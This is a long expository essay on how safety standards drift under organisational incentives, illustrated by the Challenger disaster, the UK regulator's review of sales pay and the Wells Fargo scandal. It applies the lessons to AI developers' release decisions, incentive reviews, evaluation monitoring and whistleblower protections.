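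Vaughan, a sociologist, found a cycle that repeated over many flights. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted. NASA therefore moved far from its cautious 1977 position without ever deciding to make such a large change.

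Standards can drift quickly if reviewers accept any result up to 10% worse than the last one they accepted. After ten steps of 10%, they will be accepting results about 2.6 times as bad as the original limit. If they had always measured the 10% from the original limit, they would have rejected the second step.

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to see departures from a standard as normal. The engineers couldn't observe the seals during a flight, so they had to wait for the shuttle to return. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they then worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. Their fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

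Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts a teleconference the evening before the launch, in which 34 people in three locations discussed a forecast of 22°F. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F but didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how this firm limit became a vaguer statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". By then the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas a cautious rule would have required proof that it was safe.

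Vaughan concluded that nobody at NASA broke the rules or took a risk they understood to be deadly, though many people had assumed that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Pressure to keep flying had shaped what everyone regarded as normal, so people could follow the organisation's norms and still make a terrible decision. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation."

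NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after coming to accept that foam regularly broke off and struck the spacecraft. That makes it harder to dismiss Challenger as a freak accident. Still, researchers study such cases because they ended in disaster. Other organisations may have accepted minor faults for decades without harm and received little study.

### Who rises and who leaves

Standards can also loosen when new people take over, even if nobody changes their mind. The American sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at several large companies in the early 1980s for his book *Moral Mazes* (1988). They told him that above a certain level nearly everyone was competent, so promotion depended largely on fitting in and pleasing one's boss. Successful managers often moved to a new post before the consequences of their decisions appeared, leaving someone else to take the blame.

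Jackall also tells of an accountant who reported financial manipulation to his superiors and lost his job. When Jackall described the case to managers elsewhere, many of them thought the accountant had been foolish to break the unwritten rules about loyalty to superiors. The employees Kerr surveyed at the manufacturer also expected approval for agreeing with the boss. But Jackall didn't compare the careers of people who objected with those of people who didn't, so his evidence shows only what managers believe leads to promotion.

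A modest advantage in promotion can have a large effect at the top. In a hypothetical company, half the junior staff are strict about standards and half are lenient. If lenient people are one and a half times as likely to win each promotion, then after three promotions they outnumber strict people by about 3.4 to 1 (1.5³). They hold 77% of the senior posts, although nobody has changed their mind and no manager has favoured leniency by much.

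Departures add to the drift. Suppose the company keeps hiring equal numbers of strict and lenient junior staff, but 20% of the strict ones leave each year and only 10% of the lenient ones do. Strict employees then stay half as long on average, and lenient employees eventually make up two-thirds of the junior staff. The remaining strict employees have fewer allies, which probably makes them more likely to leave too.

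Selection can work in the other direction. A company known for high standards may attract strict applicants and put off lenient ones. A departure is also ambiguous evidence, because people who object are sometimes wrong and often leave for unrelated reasons, such as better pay or a move.

### When loosening is sensible

A serious objection is that drift may just be learning. People usually write a standard before they have much experience, so they tend to make it cautious. A company that never relaxed its standards would be ignoring what it had learned. NASA's engineers had examined the seals after each flight and given technical reasons for continuing. Calling their decisions "deviance" is easier for someone who knows the outcome.

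The objection is strongest where failures would show up often and quickly. If a safeguard's designers fear a failure in one use out of 100, then 1,000 uses without a failure are excellent evidence that they were too pessimistic. The objection is much weaker for rare disasters. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. If the chance of disaster had been one in ten per flight, there would still have been an 8% chance of 24 flights without one (0.9²⁴). At one in twenty, the chance would have been 29%. NASA's record was therefore compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

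The record also contained little data on cold weather, because most launches had taken place on warmer days. The night before the launch, the discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, and that damage had occurred at both high and low temperatures. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, later included the flights without damage. It found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

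One way to distinguish learning from drift is to check whether the company changed the standard before or after it became inconvenient. A change made a year before anyone expected to fail the standard is unlikely to be self-serving. A later change is more suspicious but may still be right, since people often discover a rule's faults only when they have to apply it. It also helps to know when the company learned the reason for the change. If staff had known for a year that a test was too strict but said so only in the week the product failed, the failure probably prompted them.

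Another sign is whether the same reasons would have justified a stricter standard. Suppose a team sets aside a failed safety test because the test is unreliable. An unreliable test can also pass an unsafe product, so the team should want to recheck earlier passes too. If it wants to recheck only the failure, it is probably reasoning towards an answer it already prefers. By contrast, a team learns something when it tests a seal at 20°F and the seal holds, because the seal could have failed, which would have required a stricter limit.

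Another test is whether staff would accept the same reasons from someone else. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, physicians and financial planners showed bias about conflict-of-interest rules for their own profession. Loewenstein had heard doctors object to such a policy at a hospital and wondered whether their objections would seem ridiculous if they appeared to be about another field. A safety team could test its own argument by attributing it to a rival company.

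Most of these signs suggest that NASA's standard was drifting. Officials revised what they would accept after damage had appeared, and they treated each safe return as a reason to tolerate the damage but gave less weight to the damage as a reason to stop. But they recorded and reviewed their reasons openly, so a careful procedure is weak evidence that a standard is holding steady.

### When a leader should expect drift

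Sincere staff are most likely to drift when the evidence is complicated and open to interpretation. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that giving negotiators more background information made their judgements of fairness more self-serving. A longer report may therefore give people more material for defending the answer they want.

The risk of drift is higher when the people making the judgement work for, or closely with, those who want a particular answer, even if their own pay is fixed. It rises further when holding back costs money immediately while the harm from going ahead is rare, delayed or borne by outsiders, because mistakes then seldom correct themselves. Drift is also likely where reviewers compare each case with the last exception, and where people who approve things tend to have better careers than people who object.

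An AI developer deciding whether a new model has reached a danger threshold can easily meet most of these conditions. Test results are often ambiguous, the evaluators may be colleagues of the people waiting to launch, and the harm they are trying to prevent may never have happened before. The developer's leaders can't rely on the evaluators' confidence in their own fairness. In the last of Moore and colleagues' experiments, 57% of advisers bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were.

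## Reviewing a company's incentives before harm appears

An incentive review is a structured check, made before harm appears, of what each role and measure in a company rewards. People are poor judges of how much their own interests bias them, so reviewers rely more on pay plans, targets, deadlines and promotion records than on what staff say about their motives. There is no standard method, but a workable review has six steps.

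1. List the commitments that matter. Each should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has broken it. "We take safety seriously" is too vague, but "we won't release a model until the safety team has finished its tests" is clear. The list should include promises to outsiders, because the company's accounts may never record the harm of breaking them.
2. List who can break each commitment. This usually includes more people than those who formally approve a decision. An executive can release the model early, but a manager can also set a launch date that leaves too little time for the tests, and a tester can drop the slowest ones.
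3. Write down what those people gain and lose, and when. This covers salary, bonuses, shares, promotion, next year's budget and the approval of colleagues. Dates matter because someone who receives a bonus in March and changes jobs in June loses little from harm that appears the following year.
4. Ask how someone could score well while breaking the commitment. The features that predict distortion, such as thresholds and short measurement periods, are a good place to start. Reviewers should also check whether an honest person could reach the target at all. If the tests take ten weeks and the launch bonus expires in eight, nobody can earn it without cutting the tests short.
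5. Rank the results by severity, likelihood and how late the harm would show. A problem that costs $100,000 a month will cost $100,000 if the company notices and fixes it after one month, and $2.4 million if that takes two years.
6. Name an owner for each problem. The owner needs the authority to change the incentive, or direct access to someone who has it, and a date for reporting back.

Companies often rank risks by scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. This can rank the worst harms too low. A catastrophic harm (5) that is unlikely (1) and would stay hidden for years (5) scores 25, while a moderate harm (3) that is likely (4) and would show within months (3) scores 36. A safer method is to put any harm the company could not repair at the top of the list and use the scores only for the rest.

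### The UK review of sales incentives

The best-documented review of this kind was by a British regulator, the Financial Services Authority. Between September 2010 and September 2011, it examined how 22 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies paid their sales staff and sales managers. It checked whether the pay encouraged mis-selling, such as recommending an unsuitable product or leaving out important information. It published its findings in September 2012 and its final guidance, *Risks to customers from financial incentives*, in January 2013.

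The pay schemes at 20 of the 22 firms had features that increased the risk of mis-selling, and at six the risk was significant. Eleven of the 20 were not managing the risk properly, and another five had some shortcomings. The regulator referred one firm to its enforcement division.

Many of the features it flagged gave staff a very large reward for a few extra sales. One firm multiplied bonuses by up to eight once staff had sold enough protection insurance, and backdated the increase to cover the whole month. Another offered up to £10,000 each to the first 21 people to reach a sales target. A third reviewed salaries every quarter and moved staff between pay bands based on their sales. One adviser there, who was facing a pay cut, hurried six sales through just before the quarter ended and didn't handle them properly.

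The regulator also flagged commission-only pay, sales competitions, and much larger rewards for one product than for another. At one firm, staff could earn a bonus of up to 100% of their basic salary by selling loans and payment protection insurance, which covers a borrower's repayments after illness or job loss. They received no bonus unless at least half of their customers bought the insurance, whether or not those customers needed it.

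Several firms had already tied bonuses to the quality of sales, but often in ways that made little difference. Under the "quality gateway" that one firm presented to the regulator as a good example, staff could give incorrect advice in any number of sales and still qualify for a bonus if they did well enough on the other measures. Another firm doubled the monthly bonus of staff who made no more than one mistake, and counted getting a customer's name wrong the same as withholding key information about the product. At a third, staff who gave poor advice lost their quarterly bonus but kept monthly bonuses that in some cases came to more than £7,000 over three months. Reviewers should therefore check that a penalty exists and also work out how much a person who breaks the commitment would still earn.

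The regulator let firms keep sales bonuses but told them to work out whether and how their schemes increased the risk of mis-selling, check whether their controls were adequate, and fix any that weren't. If no control could manage the risk, the firm had to change the scheme. The regulator thought this would almost always be true of schemes in which passing a target raised the bonus on every sale in the period. Firms also had to investigate recurring problems and compensate customers who had lost out. The regulator warned firms not to move the same pressure into sales targets and performance reviews, which a review of bonuses alone would miss.

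A review should cover everything people earn, whatever the company calls it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2014) reported that some of the smallest firms paid advisers entirely from a share of fees or commission, but didn't realise that this was an incentive scheme and that the guidance on incentives applied to them.

The review is good evidence that risky pay schemes were common and that managers often didn't understand them. It is weaker evidence that these features predict harm, because the regulator judged the schemes mostly by their design and did not report how much mis-selling each one caused. A warning that applies to 20 of 22 firms also does little to identify the worst, so the shorter list of six was probably more useful. All 11 firms with poor controls agreed to improve their controls or governance, and some changed their pay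 schemes. But the regulator could punish them, and a company's own reviewers don't have that power.

### What other authorities ask about pay

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, takes a broader approach. Its *Strengthening Governance Frameworks to Mitigate Misconduct Risk* (2018) offers 19 tools, including ways to identify a firm's key responsibilities and assign them to particular people. To assess pay, a reviewer also needs the Board's separate guidance on using compensation to promote good conduct, which the Financial Stability Board (2018) described as part of the same programme. The toolkit is a set of options and not an international standard, as A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Toolkit to Abate Misconduct Risk* (2018) points out.

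American prosecutors use a more specific set of questions, the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), to assess a company's compliance programme, meaning its arrangements for preventing and detecting lawbreaking. They consider the programme's quality when deciding whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek. The department expanded the questions in March 2023 to cover pay. Good, Dunn and Wykowska (2024), in *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, note that companies can also use them to assess themselves.

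Prosecutors may ask whether the company has considered how its financial rewards affect compliance, and whether staff could meet its commercial targets while acting lawfully and ethically. They may ask what part compliance staff play in designing and awarding senior executives' incentives, and what percentage of executive pay encourages lasting ethical objectives. They may also ask how much pay the company has actually cancelled or recovered because of misconduct, which is especially useful because a company can't answer by producing a policy.

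The guidance is explicitly not a checklist, and it concerns criminal law. A company can break a public promise without committing a crime, so the people reviewing its incentives have to ask the same questions about promises that no prosecutor would enforce.

In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect*, 2026). The department encourages these companies to limit what AI agents are allowed to do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. The announcement doesn't mention pay, but AI developers would be unwise to assume that prosecutors will ignore pay, since the general guidance covers companies in every industry.

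### Who should do the review

The people responsible for a target should help review it, because they know how the measure works in practice and probably how staff get around it. But they should not review it alone, because they may earn more if the target stays, may have chosen it themselves, and may sincerely believe it does no harm. The British regulator found sales managers who earned bonuses on their teams' sales and also played a large part in checking whether those sales were proper.

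A sensible review team would include someone from risk, compliance or internal audit, someone who does the job in question, and a leader whose pay doesn't depend on the target. In its guidance, the Financial Services Authority expected senior managers to approve pay schemes and risk and compliance staff to be involved in designing them. It praised a firm that had made one senior manager formally accountable for representing customers' interests.

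Reviewers on fixed pay may still favour the people they work for, as the fixed-fee advisers did in Moore and colleagues' experiment. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether compliance staff report directly to anyone on the board, how often they meet directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings. Independence from management matters most when the review covers executives' own pay. The board should commission that part itself, because the chief executive's subordinates are unlikely to criticise the chief executive's bonus.

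An outside reviewer would be more independent but may know less about the work. Someone who read only the pay plan at Kerr's insurer, for example, would not have learned of the clerks' informal rule about doubtful claims. Interviewing people who joined in the past few months is an easy way to find such rules, because new staff still remember being surprised by them.

### The premortem

A premortem is a meeting in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The American psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team that the project has been a disaster, and each person spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons. They then take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the team uses them to strengthen the plan.

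In an incentive review, the leader could say: "It is two years from now. We have broken this commitment, and everyone involved received a full bonus. What happened?" This makes criticism part of the task, so people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. They may still avoid mentioning their manager's bonus in front of the manager, but anonymous written answers would help.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But the study compared people's explanations for imagined events, so it could not show that they were correct. The benefit also seems to have come from treating the event as certain rather than from imagining it in the past.

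In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method more directly. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. That is useful if people start out overconfident, but the result doesn't show whether a premortem would lower confidence in good plans just as much.

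Neither study tested whether a premortem can find perverse incentives. Work by Babcock and colleagues offers some indirect support, since negotiators became less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case. A premortem takes perhaps an hour, so it is probably worth trying when reviewers ask how someone could score well while breaking a commitment, though it would be a poor substitute for reading the pay plan.

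### A bonus for shipping this quarter

Suppose an AI developer has promised not to release a model with a known serious safety problem. Forty staff will each receive $50,000 if its next model ships this quarter. The company would gain $8 million more by shipping on time than by waiting until next quarter. However, tests have found a problem with a 3% chance of causing a $500 million loss, an expected loss of $15 million. The company could fix the problem with another quarter's work.

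The company should delay, because shipping now would leave it $7 million worse off on average. But everyone who will decide is among the forty staff who each gain $50,000 by shipping. Having to return the bonus after a disaster would cost each of them only $1,500 on average (3% of $50,000). A staff member would have a financial reason to delay only if she expected a disaster to cost her personally more than about $1.67 million.

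Reviewers could find this problem before the quarter began, without knowing anything about the model. They would list the promise and the people able to break it, and see that all of them received the same bonus on the same condition. They would then ask how someone could earn the bonus while breaking the promise. The easiest way is to underestimate the risk. Shipping makes financial sense for the company if the chance of disaster is below 1.6% ($8 million divided by $500 million), so staff who persuade themselves that the 3% risk is really 1.5% can justify shipping without hiding the test results.

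The reviewers would rank the bonus near the top of their list, because the possible harm is severe and might not appear until long after the staff were paid. The owner should be a director or executive who is not one of the forty. That person could change the bonus or give the decision to someone else, preferably before anyone had seen a test result.

The review would not establish that the chance of disaster is 3%, or that delay is the right decision. If another quarter's work would reduce the risk only from 3% to 2%, waiting would save $5 million on average and cost $8 million. The bonus would then push staff towards the company's more profitable choice. Reviewers would still be right to flag the bonus, since staff would have the same reason to ship even if the extra work could remove the risk entirely.

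Reviewers could also miss the problem if they compare staff pay only with the company's profit. Suppose the company would bear $200 million of the $500 million loss and the public would bear the rest. The company's expected loss is then $6 million, less than the $8 million it gains by shipping. Staff, executives and shareholders would all benefit from breaking the promise, and nobody's pay would conflict with the company's financial interest. Reviewers would find the problem only if they checked incentives against the promise.

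Some of the pressure may not appear in any pay plan. The forty staff may own shares that will rise after the launch, be tired of losing to a rival, or want people to use what they have built. If so, they might ship even without the bonus, and a company that removed it could wrongly believe it had solved the problem.

### Limits of a review

No validated score exists for predicting perverse incentives. To produce one, researchers would have to score many companies' incentives, wait several years, and check whether the companies with the worst scores broke more of their commitments. This would be difficult because companies rarely publish the pay plans of ordinary staff, and some of the harm would never come to light. Good reviews would also distort the results, because if a company fixes an incentive after a warning and no harm follows, the warning looks like a false alarm. A ranking of incentives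 is therefore a record of informed judgement, and more precise scores wouldn't make it more accurate.

A review can also become a formality, partly because the company may gain from having one on file. Under a policy that the Department of Justice adopted in March 2026, a company that reports its own crimes, cooperates and puts things right can avoid prosecution. The National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) lists an effective compliance programme among the requirements for putting things right. This gives companies a reason to build good programmes, but also to produce paperwork that only makes a programme look effective. Reviewers may also have a reason to avoid difficult questions, because if their manager counts completed reviews, they will do better by finishing quickly than by questioning the chief executive's bonus.

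A board can test its incentive reviews by asking which pay plans, targets or launch dates the company has changed because of them. If it has changed none after several years, the British regulator's findings make it hard to believe that this is because its incentives are excellent. The board can also ask reviewers to write down what they expect to go wrong and by when, then compare those predictions with what happened. This will show whether reviewers are willing to make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, though it won't produce a validated score.

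## Monitoring for damage and getting warnings heard

An incentive review tries to predict where a company's rewards will do damage. Monitoring should catch what the review misses. Monitoring can fail because the numbers make the situation look better than it is, or because people who see the problem can't get anyone powerful to act, and both happened at Wells Fargo.

The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four of the bank's independent directors oversaw the investigation with help from the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents.

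### The targets at Wells Fargo

The trouble was in the Community Bank, which ran the branches. Its staff had to sell more checking accounts, savings accounts, credit cards and other products every year. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and her head of planning set the sales goals. Managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked managers against each other. Every January a campaign raised the daily targets further, and some staff held back December accounts to count them in January.

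Branch staff's bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker who made 13 qualifying sales a day could receive $800 for the quarter. Many staff worried more about losing their jobs than about earning bonuses. The investigators read 1,341 files on staff who had left over sales misconduct and found that these employees often blamed pressure from managers but seldom mentioned bonuses. The files weren't a random sample, and people caught cheating would rather blame their managers than admit to greed. But other evidence also suggested that the pressure mattered more than the bonuses.

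Regional managers also complained that each year's goal was based on the previous year's sales, including "junk" accounts that nobody needed. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products but customers want only 800. If the next goal is 10% higher and demand hasn't changed, the branch must make 300 unwanted sales to meet it, 50% more than the previous 200.

### Early warnings and dismissals

The division set up a task force on sales misconduct in 2002. In 2004, an internal investigator reported that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Tolstedt herself wrote to John Stumpf, the future chief executive, in 2004 that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

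The bank mostly responded with training, detection and dismissals. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and resulting dismissals and resignations rose from 61 to 447. By then the division was losing about 1,000 people a year over sales misconduct, or 1% of its staff. Stumpf and Tolstedt took this as good news, a sign that 99% were behaving well. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and the bank caught another 1% the next year.

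Some regional managers wanted to change the goals. In 2012, for example, they asked Tolstedt to stop rewarding the sale of second checking accounts to customers who already had one. She agreed to a pilot only in 2016, and the bank abolished its sales goals before the pilot began. Senior managers thought the regions were just bargaining for easier targets. That suspicion was reasonable, since people usually want easier targets. But the bank could have checked it against its own data, which showed that the quality of new accounts was falling as the goals rose.

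### Why the board heard so little

Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, about the unrealistic goals in 2012. Tolstedt then ordered her to stop talking to him and to "toe the line". Loughlin called the order ridiculous, but he had no authority over the division. Its risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt. Loughlin could raise the matter with the board, and did so in early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had written about the bank's branches. He wrote in his performance review that he "should have pushed harder".

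For a while the directors heard that things were improving. In February 2015, managers lowered the risk rating for sales practices from high to medium, and the auditors said the controls they had tested were effective. In May the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the board's risk committee asked how many people the division had dismissed. A draft presentation included the 1% figure, but someone removed the figure during a call between the division's managers and the bank's lawyers. None of the participants the investigators interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson had called the figure unreliable.

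The committee instead heard about 230 dismissals from one investigation. The true totals were 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. Directors thought the problem was mostly in Southern California. They say they first learned of about 5,300 dismissals over five years when the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016.

The bank paid $185 million in those settlements: $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, its main regulator, and $50 million to Los Angeles. The Bureau's order identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and about 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. In 2017 the bank raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts, covering a longer period. The Federal Reserve capped the bank's size from 2018 to 2025, and in 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion to settle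 federal criminal and civil investigations. The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million of executives' pay.

The directors were partly investigating themselves. A briefing by the California State Assembly noted that the four included the chair of the risk committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the directors had largely ignored the board's part in the scandal. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called such reports only nominally independent. According to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, a leading adviser to shareholders had just recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors.

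The directors' own evidence supports some of this criticism. The board was badly informed, but it was also slow to act on what it knew. Papers for the audit committee had mentioned sales gaming since at least 2002. Two senior directors told Stumpf in December 2015 that Tolstedt could no longer lead the division, but she stayed until July 2016. The directors' report is a little inconsistent about what the board believed. According to one passage, many directors thought by 2015 that she was deliberately understating the problem, but according to another, most were "not yet that critical" in February 2016. The emails and dismissal records are therefore better evidence of what the directors understood than their memories are.

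### Numbers that looked reassuring

A paired measure is a second number, tracked beside a target, that gets worse if people meet the target in a harmful way. Wells Fargo had a good one in its funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers had paid more than a trivial sum. Unwanted accounts tend to stay empty, so a falling rate was a warning sign. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and the division's leaders chose to tolerate the decline.

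The bank also tied the rate to pay. From 2010, district managers risked losing some of their bonus if the rate fell below 85%, and by the end of 2013 it affected branch bankers' bonuses too. Some staff moved a customer's money into the new account, often without asking, so that the account would look used. The head of the Arizona branches treated the minimum as a target, telling a manager to work within the 87.5% guideline because funding every account meant missing sales.

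The funding rate later rose above 95%. Gaming probably doesn't explain most of that rise, since the number of accounts with suspicious deposits fell steadily between late 2013 and mid-2015. But a company can avoid doubt about whether gaming improved its numbers by having at least one paired measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay, and by asking a random sample of customers whether they wanted what they bought.

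Surveys misled the bank too. Staff entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't ask unhappy customers for a rating, and one branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. Stumpf took the division's good results in customer and staff surveys as a sign that Tolstedt was running it well.

A survey can mislead even when nobody cheats. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which the AI developer Anthropic summarised a survey of its staff. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, one such error changes the result by five percentage points. METR also recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

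High staff turnover can also be a warning. It reached 41% in the Wells Fargo division in the year to October 2012, but the division's leaders saw little to worry about because they compared the branches with shops, where such a rate is normal. Exit interviews might have told them more, but people who are leaving often want a reference and have little to gain from candour. A company will probably learn more by having an outsider interview them again a year later.

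Companies should also count the exceptions they grant to their own rules. The count may fall only because a company has loosened a rule. If it grants 12 exceptions one year and then rewrites the rule to allow those 12 cases, it may need only two exceptions the next year, even though its conduct hasn't changed. Reviewers should use the original rule to count exceptions in both years.

The share of safety objections that change a decision is hard to interpret. Suppose staff raise 50 objections one year and win 10. The next year, discouraged, they raise only their 12 strongest and win nine. The success rate has risen from 20% to 75%, but the company has made fewer changes and heard far fewer concerns. A useful record would include every objection, its date, and what the company gave up in response, since changing a sentence in a product's documentation shouldn't count the same as delaying its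 launch by a month.

### Whether more internal reports are a bad sign

Many executives treat complaints to an internal hotline as a measure of misconduct. An article from NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems, describes meetings with leadership teams whose goal was zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

The best evidence comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. According to a summary in the magazine Internal Auditor, firms with more reports tended to receive fewer and smaller government fines. Firms growing fast, or with weak governance or weak internal controls, used their systems less. In an earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact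 on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch conclude that a large number of reports suggests a firm's managers are trying to deal with problems early, and doesn't necessarily mean the firm has more of them.

This is a correlation, so it can't show that encouraging reports reduces fines. Well-run firms may have both more reports and fewer fines. The data also came from a company that sells reporting systems. But the sample is very large, and the result is strong enough to show that a hotline that gets few reports isn't proof of good conduct.

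Differences in reporting between firms mostly show where people feel able to speak, but a sudden rise within one firm may well show that something has gone wrong. At Wells Fargo, reports and confirmed fraud rose together, and the head of corporate security correctly saw that the problem was getting worse. In April 2015, Tolstedt told the risk committee that hotline allegations about sales quality had fallen by 10%. Sales quality may have improved, but allegations could also have fallen because employees were afraid to report problems or had given up on doing so.

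The share of reports that investigators confirm helps separate these explanations. In late 2015, Wells Fargo confirmed fraud or a policy violation in 75% of its sales misconduct investigations, a share that makes it hard to dismiss the reports as mere complaints. How the company punishes misconduct also matters. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment on systems in which the company punishes misconduct mildly and hesitantly. As its title suggests, such a system can do more harm than good.

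### Scores crowded just under a limit

Suppose an AI developer can release a model only if it scores below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities. Over several years, the developer records 40 scores close to the limit, 34 just below it and six just above. If the range around the limit is narrow, a score within it should be about as likely to fall on one side as the other.

The calculation is the same as for 40 tosses of a coin. Of the 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, 4,598,479 have six or fewer tails, so the chance of 34 or more scores below the limit is about 4 in a million. Luck is a very poor explanation for the pattern, but there are other possible explanations besides cheating.

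Honest work could produce exactly the same numbers. Perhaps 20 models scored below the limit on the first tests and 20 scored above it. The developer retrained the 20 that failed and tested them again, and 14 moved just below the limit. The final count would be 34 below and six above, and the limit would have served its purpose. The 14 new scores would be close to the limit because more safety training costs money and the team stopped training each model once it passed.

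Retesting without fixing anything would look almost identical. If a model's true score is exactly at the limit and the test is noisy, each attempt has a 50% chance of passing. A team that makes up to three attempts will pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), so on average 35 of 40 scores would fall below the limit.

To tell these cases apart, the developer has to keep every score, including the first, and record what the team changed between tests. It can also retest the models that passed, using a new test the team hasn't seen. A model that passed by luck will fail about half the time. A model that improved should fail less often, unless the improvement is smaller than the test's error. In that case the developer has reason to worry even though nobody cheated.

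The calculation also assumes that the 40 results are independent. Scores from ten versions of one model are more like one coin toss than ten, so the real chance could be much higher than 4 in a million. With only six scores, five or more would fall below the limit by chance 11% of the time. Developers release few major models a year, so most will need a detailed record of each decision more than this test.

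### When pay silences a warning

An employee who notices a problem may have a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which consisted of units similar to shares that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

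Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but the threat could work without being used. A former employee who spoke up would alone risk losing equity, mostly for other people's benefit. Such agreements also distort the other signals, because a company that has paid for silence will hear few criticisms from its former staff.

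Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms, told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to give up agreements that ban criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

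Ordinary shares create a milder version of this incentive. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its equity when it listed its shares in November 2026. If a warning lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000, even without an exit agreement.

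California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers, or using contracts to silence them. It protects employees who reasonably believe that the developer is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it and brief their directors every quarter.

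Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, an employee who reports that her company has ignored its framework should be protected. But the law's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. It covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer or salesperson who notices the same problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't clearly protect someone who warns that a launch bonus will distort next month's tests, because the bonus may not yet have created a danger or broken a law.

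Protection elsewhere is uneven. US securities rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would protect AI staff nationwide. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

### Outside evaluators inside AI developers

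An outsider with no shares or career at the company can speak more freely, if the company lets her see enough. In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work.

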